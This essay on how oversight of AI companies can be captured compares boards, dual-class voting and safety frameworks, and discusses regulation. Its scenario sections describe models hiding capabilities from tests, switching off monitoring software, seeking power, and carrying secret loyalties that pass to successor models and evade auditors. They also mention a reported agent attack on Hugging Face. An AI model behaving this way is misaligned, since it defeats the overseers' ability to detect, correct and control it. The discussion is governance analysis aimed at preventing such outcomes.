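When Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders made an ethics board one condition of the sale. Google never published the board's membership. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, the board first met at SpaceX in 2015, and Musk concluded that Google did not intend to let it limit anything. Musk is not a neutral witness, since he helped found a competitor a few months later, but Google has never offered evidence that the board made a decision.

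DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking more independence from Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused, and managers told staff that spring that the talks were over. Senior Google executives would make up most of the body reviewing the ethics of DeepMind's work.

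It is hard to say which side of this dispute favored oversight. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wanted a structure that would have constrained Google and might have constrained him too, but it would also have freed him from the only party that could clearly dismiss him. Hassabis still answers to Google's chief executive, who answers to the board of Alphabet, the parent company, and Google's co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold roughly half of Alphabet's votes. Unlike Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Hassabis has a superior who can overrule him. But that superior's interest is Google's business, and internal councils of Google and DeepMind staff decide whether to approve the safeguards for a risky model.

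Google tried an outside body once more. In March 2019 it announced an advisory council of eight people who would meet four times a year to discuss the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. No leader captured the council, which had no power worth capturing. The management that had created it could end it with a blog post when it became embarrassing. People who write about AI governance often count on employees to defend oversight, but here employees brought down an oversight body for reasons unrelated to how well it would have done its job.

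### Meta and SpaceX, where the leader holds the votes

The Next Web (2026) describes dual-class stock as common among large American technology companies, including Meta and Alphabet. In 2025 Zuckerberg owned less than a seventh of Meta but controlled about 61% of its votes through shares with ten votes each. In 2019 outside investors cast roughly two thirds of their votes for a proposal for an independent chair, but it failed because Zuckerberg voted against it.

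Meta's directors can legally dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he can replace them, so the company's AI policy depends unusually heavily on his opinion. In July 2024 he published a defence of releasing AI models openly, so that anyone could download them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released that way. He may have been right both times, but nobody else at the company had the power to make him explain the difference.

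Zuckerberg has agreed to be overruled on one subject, content moderation. Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020 and is funded through a separate trust, can order the company to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta has promised to obey. The board has no authority over the release of AI models, but it shows that a founder with majority control can choose to create an outside body with binding powers.

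Musk started xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a duty to consider people other than its shareholders. CNBC found in state records that the company had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. xAI bought X (formerly Twitter) on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed the combined company on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*.

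Before SpaceX's stock market listing, Musk held 12.3% of its Class A shares, which have one vote each, and 93.6% of its Class B shares, which have ten. investingLive (2026) puts his share of all votes at 85.1%. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the Class B holders elect most of the board, and the two classes together elect the rest. This is formally similar to Anthropic, where a special class also elects most of the directors and the general vote elects the others, but at SpaceX Musk controls both votes.

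Only holders of Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chair or from the board, and he holds 93.6% of those shares. Selling new Class A shares to the public reduces his 85.1% of the total vote but does not change his share of Class B. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of investment fund overseers objected in a letter that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself.

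SpaceX has also made it harder for shareholders to challenge Musk in court, as an owner of nine Tesla shares did by taking his pay there to trial. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, and its prospectus sends shareholders' disputes to compulsory arbitration and requires shareholders to hold $1 million or 3% to put forward a proposal, according to New Space Economy (2026).

This is lawful, disclosed control rather than capture, but that is little comfort to someone outside the company who worries about a dangerous model.

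Owning X also gives Musk influence over much of the public conversation about his own company, much as Facebook and Instagram do for Zuckerberg. In February 2023, Platformer reported that engineers had changed X's software to show Musk's posts to far more people after one of his posts drew less attention than one by President Biden. Musk said technical faults had kept his posts from reaching his followers. Two years later, users found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, which runs on X, had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering said an employee had added the instructions without permission, and the company removed them.

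According to the company, the second episode came from loyalty rather than an order, which is how soft power works. That loyalty may not matter much to Musk's position at SpaceX, which his votes already guarantee. But it could matter to anyone outside who tries to raise an alarm, since regulators and journalists learn about AI companies partly from a platform that one of those companies owns.

### The same questions put to each company

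| Question | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the directors? | The trust for four, the founders in effect for three | Alphabet's shareholders, with about half the votes held by Page and Brin | In effect Zuckerberg | Musk |
| Who can dismiss the leader? | The board, if the trust's four directors agree or others join them | Google's chief executive or Alphabet's board | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Musk |
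| Who decides on release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and trust approval in one case | Internal councils review the safeguards for risky models | Company leaders | Company management |
| What may the overseers know? | Directors have their usual rights, and the trust gets notice of certain actions | Outsiders have no published right to information | Directors have their usual rights | Directors have their usual rights |
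| Who can change the rules? | Several parties for the trust, the board for the safety policy | Google | In effect Zuckerberg | In effect Musk |

Anthropic is the only one of the four companies where a trust set up to protect the company's mission chooses most of the board. That is a real advantage, and OpenAI's Foundation is the nearest equivalent. But the companies differ much less in the row on releases than in the row on directors, because executives at all four make the first decision about a release, whatever oversight they face.

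### Twelve safety frameworks compared

The safety organisation SaferAI looked at that first decision more systematically. In December 2025, its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| What the researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole framework, best company | 34% (Anthropic) |
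| Whole framework, median | 18% |
| Whole framework, worst company | 8% (Cohere) |
| Risk governance, median | 20% |
| Risk governance, if one company adopted every rival's best practice | 75% |
| An executive responsible for risk, median | 0% |
| An executive responsible for risk, best company | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Involvement of internal auditors | 0% at seven of the twelve companies |

Board oversight was among the weak points, since only three of the companies had a board-level risk committee. The 75% ceiling is the most useful figure because it is based entirely on practices that at least one AI company had already promised to adopt. The typical company fell furthest below that ceiling on governance, and it could close this gap with known practices. A company could appoint an internal auditor next month, for example, whereas measuring a model's risk is a scientific problem that may remain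 unsolved for years.

The frameworks often leave discretion to the leader they might constrain. Many say that the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", without stating who makes the final decision. Some became weaker between versions with no explanation, so an outsider could not tell whether the company was making a sensible revision or retreating from its commitments.

The scores have limits. SaferAI's researchers counted whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they judged companies against an ideal that SaferAI had proposed. They relied on documents, but a company can keep unwritten promises or ignore written ones. Anthropic, which has the highest total, has since dropped its promise to pause. A high score for naming a responsible executive does not measure that executive's independence, and Anthropic gave the post to founders.

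### Overseers who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter accept that overseers may do too little, but they worry more that overseers will do too much. The people they call "mission guardians" at OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own successors and can sacrifice other people's profits. They own no shares that would lose value if they were wrong, and investors cannot vote them out in the ordinary way, so they may be either brave or careless.

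Fried and Reiter's evidence comes from the only three companies they know to have had such guardians. At two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the guardians endangered or harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They point out that some of the reportedly most safety-minded people at OpenAI later left to start competitors. They think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to prevent a repeat, because its directors must now ignore investors entirely on questions of safety. Writing before Anthropic's listing, they considered the company much safer because its investors had a "kill switch", and they expect any future company with guardians to adopt one.

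It is doubtful how much the two failures prove. Fried and Reiter themselves report that Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years before the public fight. Those years count as evidence too, but they are easy to overlook because a guardian who quietly talks a company out of something leaves no lawsuit to study. OpenAI's directors also failed partly for reasons that better preparation might have fixed.

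Investors in both AI companies also bought in knowing that directors might put the mission first, which weakens their complaint.

A kill switch that lets shareholders fire a trust can stop good interventions as well as bad ones. Suppose the trust believes that a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm to the public, and that a delay would remove the danger but cost shareholders $3 billion. If the trust is right, the delay is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of $5 billion, but shareholders who think only of their own money would still fire the trust. If the true chance is 0.1%, the delay avoids an expected loss of only $0.5 billion, so firing the trust would be right. Those shareholders have the same $3 billion reason to fire the trust in both cases.

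Guardians will also try to please whoever can remove them. If investors have that power, guardians will be pushed to favor profit, and the result is amoral drift. If the founders and their employees have it, as Mowshowitz thinks they now do at Anthropic, guardians will be pushed to favor the founders. Fried and Reiter are right that somebody should be able to remove a reckless trustee. Ideally, that person would be neither paid by the company nor led by the person under scrutiny, but neither AI company has found anyone like that. An easier safeguard would be to make guardians publish their reasons, which would have forced OpenAI's directors to test their case before acting on it.

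Readers cannot tell from the documents which way a particular set of guardians will err. Ben & Jerry's directors had the same powers under their agreement in the quiet years as in 2021, and OpenAI's board had the same right to dismiss its chief executive on the Tuesday as on the Friday. Documents are more useful for ruling things out. For example, one can be confident that SpaceX's board will not remove Musk against his will. Whether Anthropic's trustees would ever oppose Amodei depends on four or five people, and so far the public has seen them fill board seats, leave one empty for months and write a commentary at the end of an annual report.

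## How capture could lead to catastrophe, and which outside checks remain

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers can't study how a captured oversight body contributed to one. They use scenarios instead. A scenario sets out a chain of events and the assumption behind each, which helps readers see where they disagree but doesn't by itself show how likely the events are. Two scenarios are especially relevant to capture. In one, a company goes ahead with a dangerous model even though its overseers have been warned. In the other, a leader uses AI to gain power that nobody can check.

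### A warning that changes nothing

At Tarn, the hypothetical company, testers find that a new model can plan attacks on power grids and sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. They tell the safety committee, but Okell, the founder, wants to go ahead. Several more things would have to go wrong for this to end in catastrophe.

| Event | What one has to assume |
|---|---|
| The committee gets an accurate warning in time | The model did not recognise the tests and hide what it can do |
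| The committee lets the model through | Its members accept Okell's reassurances, or fear that staff and investors would leave |
| Tarn releases the model or uses it internally | Okell does not change her mind |
| No outsider intervenes | Regulators do not hear of the results, or cannot act on them |
| The harm is catastrophic | Nobody can contain the attack or shut the model down in time |

If each of the five events had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of all five would be about 3%. But loyalty to Okell could affect several of them at once. If it raised the chance of each of the three middle events to 90%, the chance of all five would be about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company with several safeguards can be much less safe than it looks if those safeguards all depend on the same person.

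This partly happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after staff had noticed suspicious activity but continued testing. The damage was limited, and nobody has shown that the safety committee had heard the warnings. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models. If they are right, outsiders are unlikely to intervene in time.

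### How near the danger is

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, thinks people could irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. He gave two main reasons.

AI systems may soon do all the work of AI researchers. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to automate this work fully within 18 months, though he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better models would then do research that produces still better models. If this feedback is strong enough, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A committee that met every three months would meet about twice during those six months.

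His other reason is that companies train AI agents to maximize reward. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done, and he thinks recent incidents show that this worry is more than theoretical.

Christiano puts the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and stresses that these are subjective beliefs. These estimates imply a risk of about 6% in each of the next two years if the first passes safely.

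The feedback is the weakest part of the argument. Christiano himself calls the evidence very uncertain, because research may run short of computing power or each new discovery may be harder than the last. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Sam Altman also said in August 2026 that the economy would take longer to adapt than he had once expected (Wheatley, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026).

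The argument from slow adoption applies better to hospitals and factories than to AI laboratories. Tarn can use a new model in its own research the day the model is finished, without waiting for customers to adopt it. But if progress is slow, a captured committee is much less dangerous, because regulators, courts and investors will have time to notice small failures and fix the problem.

### When AI does the staff's work

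In 2023 OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that the employees also used their letter to tell the board whom to appoint as lead independent directors. One of the two people they named, Bret Taylor, became the board's chair.

Staff can restrain leaders too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

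Both kinds of influence depend on the company needing its employees. In the exit-threat game, Tarn was worth 60 to its directors under Okell and 100 under a successor with the whole staff. Suppose AI systems now do a share a of the work and carry on when people leave. If a share q of the human staff walks out, dismissing Okell is worthwhile when

**100 × [1 − (1 − a)q] > 60, or (1 − a)q < 0.4**

With no automation, the directors back down from dismissing Okell if they expect 40% of the staff to leave. If AI does half the work, they back down only if they expect 80% to leave. Once AI does more than 60% of the work, they would gain by dismissing Okell even if every employee left.

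Automation could therefore free a board from the threat that defeated OpenAI's directors, provided the AI systems would work for Okell's successor. If Okell controls the accounts they run on, or has trained them to follow her, she alone could halt the company's work. The directors couldn't win the systems over with a better explanation or a guaranteed share sale, as they might have with human employees. To keep its power to dismiss the leader, a board would need to make sure, well before any dispute, that a new chief executive could run the systems from the first day.

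The staff would also lose their power to restrain Okell. An engineer who objected to a project could no longer slow it by refusing to work on it, and fewer people would see enough to warn the directors. AI systems could refuse or raise the alarm, but only if the people who trained them had wanted them to.

### A leader with loyal AI systems

Leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to seize and hold a country, and any of them may refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing these people's jobs.

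They describe three ways this could happen. AI systems might openly obey whoever heads an institution, even when the orders are illegal. A few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or hack. Or someone might give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they work normally for their users and pass their tests but serve one person's interests when it matters. With a secret loyalty, Okell's path to power might look like this:

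1. Tarn's AI systems take over most of its research. This assumes that research can be automated to that extent.
2. Okell tells a few of them to build a hidden loyalty to her into the next model. This assumes that she can change the training without anyone else's approval, or that those who notice stay quiet.
3. Each model passes the loyalty on to the one it helps to build. This assumes that auditors cannot find it.
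4. The government and the armed forces adopt Tarn's models. This assumes that they do not check the models thoroughly themselves. The loyal systems would not have to be everywhere, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.
5. Okell uses the systems to take power. This assumes that nobody can respond in time.

An oversight body would have its best chance at the second step, by requiring several people to approve any change to training and keeping records that the chief executive cannot alter. Stopping a model's release protects the public from misuse, but it can leave the leader as one of the few people who can use the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to share powerful capabilities with more than one group, and to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup.

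Okell might do all this with good intentions. In the August interview, Altman said that people who are very frightened of AI can come to feel they must protect the world, and may give up too much liberty for safety. His reasoning applies to any leader who thinks rivals are less careful, though Wheatley took it as a dig at Dario Amodei. In 2017, OpenAI's other founders feared that Elon Musk might end up with absolute control.

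Two objections are strong today. One is that competitors would prevent any one leader from getting so far ahead, since several companies have models of similar ability and nearly all the big Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. The other is that governments have police, courts and armies, and could cut the power to a data centre. These objections become weaker if Christiano is right about speed, because a rival six months behind could then be missing the equivalent of a decade's progress. A government that relied on Tarn's models for its defence might also be unable to switch them off. And heads of state might want to seize power themselves, with or without a company leader's help.

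A leader who tried this could also lose control to the AI. As a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out, the plotters would have to trust AI systems to take power for them, and could hardly use people to keep those systems in check at the same time.

### Protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who can act on it, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter, leaving out any director or executive accused in a report.

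This gives a board information that has not passed through the chief executive. It also limits a leader's control over money and jobs. A company could no longer use an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one to stop these employees from reporting.

The law has no effect on soft power. The tester at Tarn took his results to Okell because he admired her, so a right to take them elsewhere would not have changed what he did. The law also doesn't give anyone a new power to stop a release. California's legislature tried to create such a power in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

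SB 53 also covers accidents better than a quiet seizure of power. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the harm must come from a single incident. A researcher who found a hidden loyalty in a model might not be sure whether the discovery qualified.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

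The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

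The Act most strengthens overseers' formal authority and their ability to use it without losing their positions. European officials do not owe their jobs to an American founder, and a walkout at the company would not put their own institution at risk. The same rules bind rivals that sell in Europe, so a leader and staff cannot escape them simply by moving to a less careful competitor, which in Emerson's terms removes one of the leader's alternatives.

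But Europe still depends on these companies for the technology, and a leader can threaten to launch products there late or not at all. A leader can also still shape the public narrative, since voters who believe that regulation is making Europe fall behind will put pressure on the officials who enforce it. The Commission also relies heavily on companies' reports on their own tests. It is less clear how far the duties apply to models that a company never sells, which matter most if a leader wants to keep powerful AI for private use.

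### Compulsory safety committees

Fan and Nguyen would change state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would recommend a set of safety rules to the full board, require regular audits and draw on advice from inside and outside the company. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit committee that listed American companies already have. Their plan remains an academic proposal.

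A compulsory committee would make oversight more independent, and a leader could not abolish it. Having three experts would also help the committee get information, because they would know what to ask. But the committee would have little formal authority if it could only recommend rules and the board could reject them. Mark Zuckerberg or Musk could still choose who sat on it, since their votes elect the directors. A company could also reincorporate in a state without the requirement, much as SpaceX moved to Texas.

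Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's American trade body, might publish a list of willing candidates. That would make experts easier to find, but candidates hoping for several such seats would have a reason not to upset investors or founders. Westphal and Khanna's research on shunned directors suggests that this could discourage them from objecting. It would be safer for a public body to keep the list.

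### The proposals before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, three serious bills on advanced AI were before the US Congress or in draft, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Status | Who would test models | Main strength | Main weakness |
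|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Covers internal use as well as release | Most measures would start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Approval at release may come too late to control internal use |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version, with no Republican formally backing it | Independent organisations | Requires outside evaluation | No binding federal safety standards |

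It is uncertain whether the eleven AI bills that cleared committee will become law. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to block a leader's control of information and resources. Evaluators employed by the government would not need Okell's permission to run a second round of tests. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would preserve some of the staff's power to restrain their leader. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from one of the sponsors, adds that states could pass stronger protections.

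The act's timing is a serious problem. Even if Congress had passed it in early December, most of it would not have taken effect until June 2028. OpenAI's prediction, as Christiano cited it in September 2026, implies that full automation of AI research might be possible by March 2028. Only the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

An outside organisation's independence depends partly on who pays it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own verifiers, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A new official in the Commerce Department would license those verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A verifier would have some reason to be strict because the official could revoke its licence, but it would also have a reason to be lenient because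 the developer could hire someone else the next year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent. It also warns that a requirement to test before release is effective only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up.

Government evaluators who work inside a company would be exposed to its leader's soft power. American bank regulators have already had this problem. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. He found that its supervisors, many of whom worked inside the banks, were too deferential to the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also stations inspectors at the nuclear plants it regulates,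 limits how long an inspector may stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate in the same way, and a ban on joining a company soon after evaluating it would remove another reason to please its leader.

Congress could also weaken existing protections. The Great American AI Act, an earlier federal draft, included whistleblower provisions but might have overridden state laws on advanced AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

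### Influence over the regulators

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also agreed to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance. This is a weaker version of Fan and Nguyen's proposal because the companies choose the auditors, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and no law obliges anyone to act on the results.

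According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of the task force that negotiated these dates. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, was a senior executive at Uber under Travis Kalanick, and another, Scott Kupor, was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Such experience can help officials see through a company's excuses, but it can also make them more willing to accept a founder's view of what is reasonable.

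AI leaders can also influence the government more directly. Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections, then led a federal cost-cutting effort while his companies held government contracts. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has helped fund a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, and Anthropic has given $20 million to one that supports regulation. These donations are legal and may reflect sincere beliefs, but a Commerce Secretary deciding whether to block a model may know that its maker can help or hurt the president's party at the next election. Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 campaign to far exceed what companies and their allies spent on the 2026 midterms.

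Stronger regulation could also give a president more control over AI. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would see the most powerful models before the public, and a cabinet member whom the president can fire would decide which ones to block. That would be a useful check on Okell, but a president who wanted to seize power could abuse it. Sending the evaluators' findings to Congress as well as the Commerce Department would make it harder for a company leader or a president to suppress them.
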